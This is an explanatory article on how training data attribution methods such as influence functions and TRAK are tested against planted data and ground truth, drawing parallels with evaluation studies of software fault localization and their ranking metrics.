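# Testing training data attribution with planted faults and known ground truth

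## Tracing a behaviour to training data, and what could count as a check

Training data attribution scores training examples by how much they contributed to something a machine learning model does. This behaviour has to be expressed as a number, such as the probability that a language model gives a certain answer. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines an attribution method as a function that takes a behaviour and a training set and returns one score for each example. The examples can then be ranked by score. A large score represents a strong effect, and a positive score means that the example reinforced the behaviour, by the usual convention set out in *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Developers want these rankings so that they can find the data behind false or toxic answers and choose better data for the next model.

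Any attribution method will produce a list of training documents, but checking the list is hard because a trained model contains no record of what it learned from each document. Researchers therefore build cases in which they already know the responsible data, and score the methods against them. Software engineers had already done this with tools that rank the lines of a program by how likely each is to contain a bug. They tested the tools on bugs they had planted themselves, then disagreed about whether success on planted bugs carries over to real ones.

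### Training, loss and gradient

A neural network computes its output from its input using a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, whose values are set by training. For a language model, a training example is a piece of text. The loss on that text measures how badly the model predicted each next token (a word or part of a word). For each token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of only 0.01.

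The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Each training step computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and moves every parameter a little in the opposite direction. Over many thousands of steps, all the examples adjust the same set of parameters.

### The question, and the direct way to answer it

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, frame attribution as a counterfactual question: how would the model's prediction change if a given training example had been absent? Leave-one-out retraining answers this directly by removing the example, training again, and comparing the predictions. Doing this for every example in a training set of n takes n further training runs.

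Retraining takes even more compute than that, because two runs on identical data produce slightly different models. Random starting weights and the random order of the examples can shift a prediction by more than one document does. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) therefore defines the target as an average over training runs, and likens it to the average effect of a treatment in a medical trial. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on more efficient attribution, measured the effect of removing each of 50 examples from the training of GPT2-small, a very small language model by present standards. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on the full data and 50 models that each left out one of the examples, which made 2,550 runs in total.

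### The influence function

An influence function estimates the answer from a single trained model. Suppose that training has reached the lowest possible average loss, so that the gradient of the average loss is zero. Now give one document d a little extra weight ε. The lowest point moves, and at the new lowest point the old gradient and the added push, ε∇L(d), must cancel. Close to the old minimum the gradient changes in proportion to the movement of the parameters, and the factor of proportion is the Hessian H, the table of second derivatives of the average loss. The parameters therefore move by about −εH⁻¹∇L(d). Multiplying this movement by the gradient of the loss on the query q, the output under study, shows that the query's loss falls by about ε times

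score(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this form of the score. Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front because they measure the increase in loss rather than the decrease. Removing the document corresponds to ε = −1/n.

The right-hand factor, ∇L(d), gives the direction in which the document pushes the weights, and the left-hand factor, ∇L(q), gives the directions that matter to the query. If the two have nothing in common, the score is zero, however striking the document is. The inverse Hessian between them corrects for the effect of the rest of the training data, which Koh and Liang describe as "resistance". Where many other examples hold a weight in place, one document can hardly shift it.

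A model with two parameters shows how much the middle factor can matter. Let the query's gradient be (1, 1), document A's (2, 0) and document B's (0, 1). The dot product with the query's gradient is 2 for A and 1 for B. Now suppose the loss has a curvature (second derivative) of 4 along the first parameter and 0.5 along the second. Dividing by the curvature gives A a score of 2/4 = 0.5 and B a score of 1/0.5 = 2, so B now ranks above A. Koh and Liang found the same kind of reversal in a simple classifier that told handwritten ones from sevens. Every training image of a seven seemed to help the model recognise a given seven when the Hessian was left out, but many of them turned out to be harmful when it was included.

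Koh and Liang also compared the estimates with real retraining. For a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits, they removed the 500 most influential training images one at a time, and the predicted and actual changes matched closely. The derivation suits such a model because its training loss has a single lowest point that training can reach. Large neural networks have no unique lowest point, and developers usually stop training before reaching any. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) say that for neural networks the formula is a poor match for the leave-one-out question. They interpret it as approximating what would happen if one adjusted the finished weights to an extra document while keeping the weights and the model's other predictions close to where they were. This is a narrower question than the one Koh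 and Liang began with, which is one reason the formula needs testing.

### The methods in brief

The Hessian of a model with billions of parameters is too large to write down, let alone invert, and much of the difference between methods is in what they use instead.

Gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian. It takes the dot product of the document's gradient and the query's, or the cosine of the angle between them so that longer gradients don't score higher just because of their length. EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues applied to models of up to 52 billion parameters, approximates the Hessian separately for each layer, using two much smaller matrices that take little compute to invert. TRAK shortens each gradient by random projection and then treats the network as a logistic regression, a simple model with a good, long-established leave-one-out formula. It can average the result over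 several trained models.

Other methods use the training trajectory, not just the finished model. TracIn adds up gradient similarities over saved checkpoints, weighting each by the size of the training steps there. SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and treats gradients and curvature as constant within each. MAGIC differentiates through every step of the run. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), presenting the attribution software library *Bergson*, advise users to get as close to MAGIC's approach as their computing resources allow. Trajectory methods need intermediate checkpoints, which outsiders seldom have for the main training of a published model.

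Two retrieval baselines, BM25 and representation similarity, make no causal estimate. BM25, a standard search engine formula, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Representation similarity compares the activations (the numbers computed inside the network) that a document and a query produce. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, classes both as non-attribution baselines and criticises earlier work for often leaving out such simple methods. Any test should include them, because a method that needs thousands of gradient computations is not worth the extra computation if it finds no more than a word search.

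### Ranking the lines of a faulty program

Fault localization is the ranking of the parts of a program by how likely each is to contain the bug behind a failing test. In the vocabulary that de Souza, Chaim and Kon (2016), in *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization*, take from an engineering standard, a fault is an incorrect step in the program and a failure is the wrong behaviour that a user sees. The most studied techniques record which statements run in each test, and score a statement higher the more its running goes together with failure. A widely used score is the Ochiai coefficient, which came to software from molecular biology:

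Ochiai = ef / √((ef + nf) × (ef + ep))

Here ef is the number of failing tests that run the statement, nf the number of failing tests that skip it, and ep the number of passing tests that run it. A statement that runs in every failing test and in no passing one scores 1.

Suppose a four-statement program calculates the postage for a parcel. It should charge 4, plus 6 if the parcel is heavy and 10 if it is going abroad, but the programmer typed a minus sign instead of a plus in the third statement. Three tests should give 4, 10 and 20, but the program prints 4, 10 and 0.

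| Statement | Light, domestic (passes) | Heavy, domestic (passes) | Heavy, abroad (fails) | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the fee to 4 | runs | runs | runs | 0.58 |
| 2. If heavy, add 6 | skipped | runs | runs | 0.71 |
| 3. If abroad, subtract 10 | skipped | skipped | runs | 1.00 |
| 4. Print the fee | runs | runs | runs | 0.58 |

The faulty statement ranks first because the second test runs the surcharge for heavy parcels and passes. Without that test, statements 2 and 3 would tie at 1.00. The score measures association. The programmer confirms the fault afterwards by changing the minus to a plus, which makes the failing test pass.

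### How far the two problems match

Tracing a behaviour to training data is similar enough to debugging a program for the comparison to be useful. A training example corresponds to a program statement, an unwanted output to a failing test, and removing the example and retraining to a patch. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016) already treated training data this way. In its example, a script has mislabelled all five cars in a training set as animals, and the resulting classifier labels a new car as an animal. The user switches the labels on random groups of training points, retrains each time, and finds that the groups containing several cars change the answer most.

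De Souza and colleagues distinguish seeded faults, which experimenters put into a program on purpose, from real faults, which arise during ordinary development. Attribution research has a similar distinction between planted data and natural behaviours, which nobody planted.

The parallel fails because training examples can't be ruled out as causes the way program statements can. A statement that never runs in a test cannot have produced that test's wrong output, whereas every training example changed the shared weights to some degree. A behaviour may also have no small set of examples behind it. Grosse and colleagues scanned millions of training texts for their influence on particular answers. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1 per cent of texts accounted for between 12 and 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the answer. Influence was therefore heavily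 concentrated, but 1 per cent of a scan this size is still tens of thousands of texts.

Their second measurement supports the same conclusion. On their scale, a text with an influence of 1 multiplies the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. They plotted scores for eight answers in their 52-billion-parameter model, and no text reached 1 and few passed 0.1. A long answer needs a much larger increase than that to become likely, so they concluded that many texts had jointly produced these answers. The estimates depend on the influence function, which has the weaknesses already described, and on a sample of the training data. Still, they would have to be very wrong for the cause to be one bug rather than tens of thousands of small contributions.

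A fault is incorrect by definition, because the program departs from what its makers required, while a sound document can contribute to a bad output. Ochiai uses both passing and failing tests, whereas a document's influence score uses only the one output under study. Park and colleagues and Quirke and colleagues both point out that most attribution methods assume the effect of removing a group of documents equals the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Two documents that state the same fact break this assumption, because either can be removed without loss as long as the other stays.

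### Three things to check a ranking against

Ground truth is the reference against which an experimenter marks a ranking, and the literature uses three kinds of it.

With planted data, the experimenter adds or alters examples to cause a known behaviour, then tests whether the attribution method finds them. Yu and colleagues taught a model invented functions with names it had never seen. *DataDignity* (2026) further trained models on 3,537 fabricated encyclopedia articles. Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless ones. The answer key is exact and easy to produce, provided that the planted examples, and nothing else in the data, cause the behaviour.

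The retraining effect is the change in behaviour measured when the experimenter retrains the model without chosen examples. It measures the counterfactual directly, but requires the compute already described. Versions that need less compute remove examples in groups, or compare a method's predictions with the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data, as the linear datamodeling score does.

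Judged evidence consists of readers' judgements, or labels in an existing dataset, about which documents support an answer. In their task on facts, Jiao and colleagues use documents labelled as relevant or irrelevant to a statement. Such labels exist for behaviours that nobody planted, but they record what a text says, which may differ from what the model learned from it. Park and colleagues say that looking through the top-ranked examples by eye, the informal version of this check, is a useful sanity check but often subjective and unreliable.

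These references can give different answers for the same model. Suppose a model has a 0.90 probability of completing "The capital of Veldania is" with "Orsk", and we suspect four documents in its training data of causing this. The country, the city and all the figures, including those for removing the documents, are invented.

| Document | Planted to teach this fact? | Fall in probability when removed alone | Would a reader call it evidence? |
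|---|---|---|---|
| A. States that Orsk is the capital of Veldania | yes | 0.01 | yes |
| B. States the same in other words | yes | 0.01 | yes |
| C. Lists other countries in the form "The capital of X is Y" | no | 0.30 | no |
| D. Planted for another question; mentions that Veldania's parliament sits in Orsk | no | 0.00 | yes |

The planter's key lists A and B. A reader would also pick D, which supports the answer although the model didn't use it. Removing one document at a time and retraining puts C first, because without C the model no longer reliably continues a sentence of this form with a city. A and B seem almost irrelevant in this test because each makes up for the loss of the other. Removing both might lower the probability of the answer to 0.05, so even the retraining reference depends on how many documents are removed. A method that ranks C first would pass the single-removal test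 but fail the other two.

A real benchmark contains something close to document C. To test whether surface resemblance misleads attribution methods, Yu and colleagues added distractors to some of their training sets. Each is a single line about a different function, with exactly the wording of the test question and the same answer symbol. Their key marks these lines as not responsible for the answer, since they contain no information about the function in question. But training on such a line also teaches the model to give that symbol after that wording. A high rank for the line may be a mistake caused by the resemblance, or it may reflect a real effect on the answer, and the only way to find out is to train again without the line.

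## How ranked lists of suspects are scored, and whether the scores reflect usefulness

An experimenter who has an answer key still needs to score the ranking against it. Different scoring methods can give conflicting results, because a list may be good at the top and poor lower down, or the reverse. Software engineers have argued about which score to use, and some have watched programmers work with the lists.

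### The measures

The EXAM score is the most popular measure in fault localization, according to *Evaluating and improving fault localization* (Pearson, Campos and colleagues, 2017). It is the rank of the faulty statement divided by the number of statements in the program, so a fault at rank 20 in a program of 1,000 statements scores 0.02. Lower scores are better. Another measure, top-N, is the share of faults that a tool places among its first N suspects, regardless of program size.

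Four other measures come from the testing of search engines and classifiers:

- Precision at k is the share of the first k items that are responsible.
- Recall@N, where N is the number of responsible examples in the data, is the share of them that appear among the first N. With this choice of N it equals precision at N.
- Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the first responsible item. Mean reciprocal rank averages this over many queries.
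- AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. The usual estimate takes the precision at the position of each responsible item and averages these values. It equals 1 when all the responsible items come before everything else.

Suppose an experimenter plants 10 examples in a training set of 1,000, and two attribution methods rank the set for the same query. Method A puts one planted example first and the other nine at ranks 40, 80, 120 and so on up to 360. Method B puts three distractors first, followed by all 10 planted examples at ranks 4 to 13.

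| Measure | Method A | Method B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAM score of the first planted example | 0.001 | 0.004 | A |
| Planted example in the top 3 | yes | no | A |
| Reciprocal rank | 1.00 | 0.25 | A |
| Precision at 5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | B |
| Recall@10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | B |
| AUPRC | 0.13 | 0.60 | B |

Method B's reciprocal rank is a quarter of Method A's, even though B found the whole planted set with three mistakes. A reader who stops after three documents would still do better with A. Reciprocal rank is also much more sensitive to changes near the top of the list. Moving the first planted example from rank 2 to rank 1 adds 0.5, while moving it from rank 100 to rank 10 adds only 0.09, so the mean over many queries depends mostly on how often a method ranks a planted example first.

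### Ties, base rates and the number of culprits

The order of items with the same score is arbitrary. In *Improving Fault Localization by Integrating Value and Predicate Based Causal Inference Techniques*, Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski (2021) give an example from Google's Closure compiler in which the faulty condition had the same Ochiai score as 23 other items. They gave the condition the group's average rank, 17th, but an arbitrary order could have put it anywhere from about 5th to about 28th.

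The average rank is too harsh when several of the tied items are faulty, since a programmer needs to reach only one of them. Zou, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations*, therefore use the expected rank of the first faulty item. If a tied group starts at rank s and contains t items, f of them faulty, and no faulty item ranks higher, their formula simplifies to

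expected rank = s + (t − f)/(f + 1)

For 24 tied items starting at rank 5, this gives a rank of 16.5 if one item is faulty and about 8 if five are. Gradient scores rarely tie exactly, except for duplicate documents. But BM25 gives a score of zero to every document that shares no words with the query, so many thousands of documents can tie in a large training set. A comparison between BM25 and a gradient method may then depend on how the experimenter orders the tied documents.

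The base rate, or share of responsible examples in the data, determines how well a random ranking would do. If 10 of 1,000 examples are planted, a random ranking has at least one of them in its top ten about 10 per cent of the time. If 100 are planted, this rises to about 65 per cent, and the AUPRC of a random ranking rises from 0.01–0.02 to about 0.1. A published AUPRC of 0.3 is therefore impressive on the data of Jiao and colleagues, where fewer than 1 per cent of examples are unsafe, but would be no better than random on a set where a third of the examples were planted.

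A score also depends on whether the user has to find one culprit or all of them. Pearson and colleagues note that 76 per cent of real bug fixes change more than one statement, and they score each fault in three ways, according to whether a programmer needs to find any one of the faulty statements (the best case), half of them (the average case) or all of them (the worst case). For the ten planted examples above, the three cases give ranks of 1, 160 and 360 for method A and 4, 8 and 13 for method B, so A is better only if finding one example is enough.

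On 395 real bugs, Pearson and colleagues report these results for DStar, a formula that uses the same counts of passing and failing tests as Ochiai:

| What the programmer must find | In the top 5 | In the top 10 | In the top 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one faulty statement | 30% | 39% | 82% |
| Half of them | 18% | 26% | 69% |
| All of them | 17% | 23% | 57% |

For formulas of this kind, the choice among the three cases explained about 150 times as much of the variation in EXAM scores as the choice of formula did. The choice of case had little effect on which methods scored best, but readers can't compare scores from different papers unless they know which case each paper used.

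The ranking of methods can also depend on how their results are averaged over many faults. Pearson and colleagues compared seven methods on 310 of these bugs. Metallaxis, which makes small changes to each statement and checks whether the test results change, had the best average placing but the second-worst mean EXAM score. It was usually slightly ahead of the other methods, but it ranked a few faults extremely low, and these dominated the mean.

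Zou and colleagues similarly object to the EXAM score because most of the positions that affect it are too far down the list for anyone to look at. For example, in their results on 357 real bugs, BugLocator, which ranks files by how closely their text resembles the bug report, had a mean EXAM score of 0.212. A method that lists the functions that were running when the program crashed had a worse score, 0.311, yet it placed 38 of the faults in its top five. BugLocator placed none there, partly because it gives every statement in a file the same score.

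### Programmers with a ranked list

All these measures treat a high rank as useful. For a human user, this assumes that the programmer reads the list from the top, recognises the fault on reaching it, and stops. Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, tested this assumption by giving graduate students two bugs to fix, with 30 minutes for each. One bug was in a version of Tetris (2,403 lines of code), where square blocks moved upwards when the player rotated them. The other was in NanoXML (4,408 lines), a library for reading XML files, which reported mismatched tags in a file whose tags matched.

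The tool was a plain list of statements, ranked by a formula called Tarantula that belongs to the same family as Ochiai. Clicking on a statement opened it in the code. In the main experiment, 24 students worked on one bug in Tetris and one in NanoXML, using the list for one and only ordinary debugging tools for the other. Tetris took an average of 12 minutes 42 seconds with the list and 14:14 without it, and NanoXML took 20:16 with the list and 22:30 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. For the ten students who fixed both bugs, Tetris took 8:51 with the list and 14:28 without it, which was a significant difference. The list gave them no significant advantage on NanoXML, the harder task.

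In a follow-up experiment, Parnin and Orso tested directly whether a better rank helps. They split ten more students into two groups and gave both groups the list for both bugs, but moved the faulty statements to new positions in one group's lists.

| Bug | Time with the original rank | Time with the altered rank |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 10:12 (rank 7) | 12:36 (rank 35) |
| NanoXML | 15:12 (rank 83) | 18:30 (rank 16) |

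None of these differences was significant, and on NanoXML the students whose list ranked the fault much higher were slower. With so few people, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect, so it doesn't establish that rank is unimportant.

Click records, most of them from the main experiment, show that students did not read the list in order. In 37 per cent of their moves they jumped more than one position, and each student changed direction about ten times on average. Four of the students for whom the Tetris fault had dropped to rank 35 got round the low rank by opening a statement at rank 3 in the same function. Students also failed to recognise the fault when they saw it. Ten people in the main experiment clicked on the faulty statement, but only one of them stopped using the tool at that point, and the others continued for another ten minutes on average.

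Parnin and Orso recommend that researchers report a fault's absolute rank, not its rank as a percentage of the program. The faulty statement in NanoXML ranked 83rd, within the top 2 per cent, but several students gave up on the list because it contained so many false leads. They also found that filtering the list by an obvious word such as "colon" or "prefix" would have moved the faulty statement into the top five. Combining a mediocre ranking with a user's own hunch could therefore have helped more than greatly improving the ranking.

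The practice they criticised has continued. *Evaluating the Impact of Experimental Assumptions in Automated Fault Localization* (2023) found that 55 per cent of the experiments it surveyed relied on at least one of three untested assumptions. One is that the number of statements read before the first faulty one reflects debugging effort. The others are that developers fix a bug at its root cause, and that the root cause lies in a single statement.

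Later user studies give more support to rank as a measure of usefulness. In *Understanding the use of spectrum-based fault localization*, de Souza, Lauretto and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment in which 36 professional developers worked on 16 real bugs. Developers whose tool ranked the fault in its top five found more bugs, and found them faster, than those whose tool ranked it sixth to tenth, who still found more than developers without a tool. In another experiment, with 207 participants, a list helped only when the fault was near the top, and even then it could slow people down.

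In the 2023 study, 26 people each tried to fix one bug with a ranked list and one without. Twelve found the bug with the list and five without it, and the list helped even when the fault was not among the first positions. More people also reached the faulty method (a named block of code) with the list. So a better rank seems to help within the first ten places or so. Parnin and Orso's small follow-up compared rank 7 with rank 35 and rank 83 with rank 16, so it made no comparison within that range. People can still find a fault further down the list through its neighbours in the code.

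### What practitioners would accept, and what a large program allows

Kochhar, Xia and colleagues (2016), in *Practitioners' expectations on automated fault localization*, asked 386 practitioners from more than 30 countries what would make them willing to use a fault localization tool. Pearson and colleagues cite the survey for the finding that 98 per cent would consider a tool useful only if it put the fault in its top ten. According to the summary in *On Usefulness of the Deep-Learning-Based Bug Localization Models to Practitioners* (2019), only about 17 per cent would be satisfied with the top ten, and most wanted the fault in the top five. A tool would have to succeed 75 per cent of the time to satisfy 75 per cent of the practitioners.

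Existing methods fall far short of this. Pearson and colleagues' best method had a faulty statement in its top five for 36 per cent of real bugs, even when finding any one faulty statement counted as a success. However, the survey recorded what people said they would want, and the participants in the 2023 experiment benefited from lists that most of Kochhar's respondents would have rejected. About half of the respondents preferred a tool that names a method to one that names a single line, and methods are easier to locate.

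The gap is wider for large programs. In *A Critical Evaluation of Spectrum-Based Fault Localization Techniques*, Keller, Grunske and colleagues tested 33 ranking formulas on AspectJ, an extension of the Java programming language with up to about 500,000 lines of code. They manually reviewed 350 reported bugs and kept the 88 that suited this kind of method. Most of the others were requests for improvements or had fixes that changed no identifiable faulty line.

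A developer who read the first 1,000 lines of a ranked list would have found at most 11 of the 88 bugs with any of the formulas, even if every tie fell in the formula's favour. With average luck on the ties, the developer would have found at most 5. One formula, Overlap, gave so many lines the same score that the share of bugs found in 1,000 lines could range from under 5 per cent to about 20 per cent, depending only on the order of the ties.

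Percentages don't show how much a developer has to read. A developer who read 10 per cent of AspectJ would find 35 per cent of the bugs, averaged over the formulas, which is close to the 36 per cent that an earlier study reported for small programs. But 10 per cent of AspectJ is tens of thousands of lines. The problem is worse for attribution because training sets are larger than programs. In a training set of ten million documents, a culprit at rank 10,000 has an EXAM score of only 0.001, but a developer working down the list would have to read 10,000 documents to reach it.

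Part of the failure on AspectJ came from the tests, not the formulas. For 31 of the 88 bugs, no test ran the faulty code, so the data contained no evidence against it. The formulas still produced a full ranking for each of these bugs, including a top ten, just as they did for the others.

### Lists that no person reads

One reply to these results is that a program may be using the list instead of a person. An automated repair tool goes down the list, tries changes to each suspicious statement, and reruns the tests. It can work through a long list without understanding the fault. Pearson and colleagues cite an analysis in which repair tools performed best when they considered the top 200 statements. DStar does much better by that standard, since it had a faulty statement in its top 200 for 82 per cent of bugs and in its top ten for only 39 per cent.

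The reply holds up well for repair tools, although the published results may overstate how well the tools work. *Comparing Developer-Provided to User-Provided Tests for Fault Localization and Automated Program Repair* (Just, Parnin and colleagues, 2018) found that repair tools produce fewer correct fixes, and take longer, when they work from users' tests instead of those supplied by the program's developers. Attribution experiments run a similar risk if the person who planted the data also writes the queries, because a real user doesn't know which question will bring out the behaviour most clearly.

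The reply applies only partly to attribution. A repair tool can check each suspect by rerunning the tests, which is usually far quicker than training a model. Checking a training document the same way means retraining the model without it, and doing that for each of 200 documents would take too much compute on a large model. An automatic filter has to delete everything above some cut-off at once, after which the developer retrains once.

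### Choosing a measure for attribution

The right measure therefore depends on what the user will do with the list. A developer who wants to know why a model gave a strange answer might be willing to read ten documents. One responsible document may be enough to explain the answer, so the natural measure is how often a method puts at least one in its top ten. Mean reciprocal rank is a reasonable alternative if the developer is likely to stop sooner. The EXAM score is useless here, and AUPRC is affected by positions the developer will never reach.

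Even if a method scored perfectly on these measures, its user would still have to recognise the responsible document. Parnin and Orso's students had trouble seeing that a statement was faulty even when they were looking at it. A responsible training document may be even harder to recognise, because there may be nothing wrong with it. In the Veldania example, a reader would probably skip document C, which only listed other capitals, and choose one that looked relevant. Documents also don't have neighbours in the way that statements do. A programmer who finds the right function is close to the bug. The nearest equivalent for a document is its source, such as a website or a dataset, but knowing the source helps only if the other responsible documents came from the same place.

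Now suppose the developer intends to delete 1,000 documents and retrain. The order within the 1,000 doesn't matter, only the share of the responsible documents it includes. This share is recall at a cut-off of 1,000. The cut-off depends on the developer's plans and need not match the number of planted examples. In the example with ten planted documents, deleting the top 100 would remove all ten under method B but only three under method A. If any one of the remaining seven is enough to teach the behaviour, the model retrained after A's deletion would still learn it, despite A's perfect reciprocal rank. Pearson and colleagues' worst case, in which the user must find every responsible document, is the right one to use here.

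Recall also doesn't measure the harm from deleting documents that weren't responsible. If only ten of the 1,000 deleted documents are responsible, the other 990 are removed needlessly. Losing them hardly matters in a training set of ten million, but it would remove about a tenth of a set of 10,000, possibly including examples that taught the model something useful. Precision at the cut-off therefore matters as well for small training sets. After deletion, the developer can measure the retrained model's behaviour directly and compare it with that of a model retrained without 1,000 documents chosen at random.

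A developer choosing or reweighting data for the next model needs roughly correct scores for the whole training set, including documents that weaken a behaviour, rather than a short list of suspects. Top-N and reciprocal rank leave out nearly all of those scores, so a rank correlation over many retrained models, such as the linear datamodeling score, works better here.

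## Seeded bugs against real bugs: the 2017 replication of fault localization studies

To use any of these measures, experimenters must already know where the bugs are, and for many years researchers mostly made the bugs themselves. Pearson and colleagues list 13 earlier comparisons of fault localization methods, in which nearly all the faults were artificial. Students or researchers wrote some by hand, and tools produced the rest as mutants, which are copies of a program with one small mechanical change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. The earlier studies had fewer than 60 real faults in total, mostly from a single program. Nobody knew whether the methods that were best at finding artificial faults were also the best at finding real ones.

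### Two kinds of fault in the same statements

The real faults in the 2017 study came from Defects4J, a public collection of 395 bugs from six open-source Java programs. For each bug, it contains the faulty program, the developers' fixed version, and a test suite with at least one test that fails because of the bug. Pearson and colleagues took the fixed version and made mutants only in the statements that the fix had changed, so each artificial fault was in the same place as a real one and was run against the same test suite. They dropped mutants that no test detected and faults that took too long to analyse, which left 2,995 artificial faults matched to 310 real ones. The analysis took more than 100,000 hours of processor time.

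They compared seven methods. Five are coverage-based. These are Ochiai and four formulas that use the same counts of passing and failing tests (ef, nf and ep), together with the total numbers of failing tests F and passing tests P:

- Tarantula = (ef/F) / (ef/F + ep/P)
- Barinel = 1 − ep/(ep + ef)
- Op2 = ef − ep/(P + 1)
- DStar = ef² / (ep + nf)

MUSE and Metallaxis are mutation-based. They make many mutants of the faulty program and rerun the tests on each one. They treat a statement as suspicious if changing it affects the failing tests but not the passing ones. MUSE counts a failing test only if the mutant makes it pass, while Metallaxis counts any change in how the test fails, such as a different error message.

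### The results

These are the mean EXAM scores (lower is better) when finding any one faulty statement is enough:

| Method | Artificial faults | Place | Real faults | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metallaxis | 0.0432 | 1 | 0.0753 | 6 |
| Op2 | 0.0503 | 2 | 0.0476 | 5 |
| DStar | 0.0510 | 3 | 0.0404 | 1 |
| Ochiai | 0.0514 | 4 | 0.0405 | 2 |
| Barinel | 0.0562 | 5 | 0.0416 | 3 |
| Tarantula | 0.0569 | 6 | 0.0429 | 4 |
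| MUSE | 0.0781 | 7 | 0.2061 | 7 |

Whether real faults were harder to find than artificial ones depended on the method. All five coverage-based formulas did slightly better on real faults, while both mutation-based methods did much worse.

Kendall's tau measures how well two orderings agree. It is the number of pairs they rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It equals 1 for identical orderings and −1 for reversed ones. Seven methods make 21 pairs, and the two orderings here agree on 12 and disagree on 9, so tau is 3/21, or about 0.14. All nine disagreements involve Metallaxis or Op2. Six of the agreements are pairs that include MUSE, which comes last in both orderings. Without MUSE, tau falls to −0.2.

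Pearson and colleagues also checked ten claims from the earlier literature that one method beats another:

| Published claim | On artificial faults | On real faults |
|---|---|---|
| Ochiai beats Tarantula | upheld | no significant difference |
| Barinel beats Ochiai | reversed | no significant difference |
| Barinel beats Tarantula | upheld | no significant difference |
| Op2 beats Ochiai | upheld | reversed |
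| Op2 beats Tarantula | upheld | no significant difference |
| DStar beats Ochiai | upheld | no significant difference |
| DStar beats Tarantula | upheld | no significant difference |
| Metallaxis beats Ochiai | upheld | reversed |
| MUSE beats Op2 | reversed | reversed |
| MUSE beats Tarantula | reversed | reversed |

Pearson and colleagues confirmed seven earlier claims on artificial faults but none on real ones. They concluded that artificial faults are not useful for predicting which method will best find real faults.

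### Why mutation-based methods find mutants easily

The faulty postage program described earlier shows the main reason. Its fault, a minus sign in place of a plus, is the kind of change a mutation tool makes. A mutation-based method tries the same kinds of change on every statement, so one of its mutants turns the minus back into a plus. The failing test then passes, no other test breaks, and the faulty statement gets the highest possible score. Pearson and colleagues call such a fault reversible, because a second mutant cancels the first.

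Some mutants are not reversible. If the tool replaces the condition "a and b" with "true", no single further mutation will restore it. Pearson and colleagues found that a single mutant could undo almost none of the real faults. This is because fixes for real bugs tend to add a missing case or change several statements at once.

MUSE depends heavily on reversibility because it ignores a failing test unless a mutant makes that test pass. On artificial faults, it ranked the fault higher than Op2 did in 1,874 cases and lower in 1,001, but it did so badly where it failed that its mean EXAM score was still the worst of the seven techniques. On real faults, it ranked the fault higher than Op2 did in only 115 cases and lower in 193.

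A benchmark with the wrong share of reversible faults can give the better score to the wrong method, however many faults it contains. For example, suppose that in a program of 1,000 statements, method A ranks every reversible fault 1st and every other fault 200th, while method B ranks every fault 50th. If 80 per cent of the faults are reversible, A has a mean EXAM score of 0.041, which is better than B's 0.050. If 5 per cent are reversible, A's score is 0.190 and B is better. The methods tie when about 75 per cent of the faults are reversible.

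Artificial faults favor mutation-based methods in another way too. About 10 per cent of the real faults involve a statement that the mutation tool could not change, often because deleting a "return" or "break" would stop the program from compiling. Mutation-based methods cannot score such a statement, so they rank it last. Artificial faults never have this problem, because Pearson and colleagues used the same tool, Major, to plant the faults and to search for them, so every planted fault is in a statement the tool can change.

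This gap in the rankings can be partly repaired. Pearson and colleagues built a mutation-based method that also uses coverage and falls back on DStar for statements the tool can't change. Its mean EXAM score on the 395 real faults was 0.039, against 0.078 for the best purely mutation-based method and 0.040 for DStar. The poor result for Metallaxis on real faults therefore reflects missing scores for some statements more than a flaw in the idea of changing a statement to see what happens.

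A planted test of training data attribution could be biased in the same way. For example, if the experimenter copies the query's wording into the planted documents, a word search will find them more easily than it would find the documents behind a natural behaviour.

### How well the finding holds up

The conclusion depends heavily on using mean EXAM scores, because Metallaxis has the best average placing on real faults. The longer technical report, *Evaluating & improving fault localization techniques* (Pearson, Campos and colleagues, 2016), gives the average placings of all seven methods for a slightly larger set of faults. MUSE falls from first place on artificial faults to last on real ones, but the other six methods keep the same order, apart from two ties.

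The fault-by-fault results for the ten claims show the same thing. Ochiai ranked the fault higher than Tarantula did on 66 of the 310 real faults and lower on only 12, with ties on the rest. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if the two formulas were equally good, although their mean EXAM scores did not differ significantly. Op2 ranked the fault higher than Ochiai did on 60 real faults and lower on 31, but it had the worse mean score because some of its losses were large. For all seven claims that survived on artificial faults, the supposedly better method also won on more real faults than it lost, though for Barinel against Tarantula the count was only one to none.

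That last comparison was unlikely to show much, because within any one program both formulas depend only on the ratio of ep to ef. They therefore give the same ranking to the statements that at least one test runs. The two methods tied on 309 of the 310 real faults, and the whole difference between their mean scores comes from the remaining fault.

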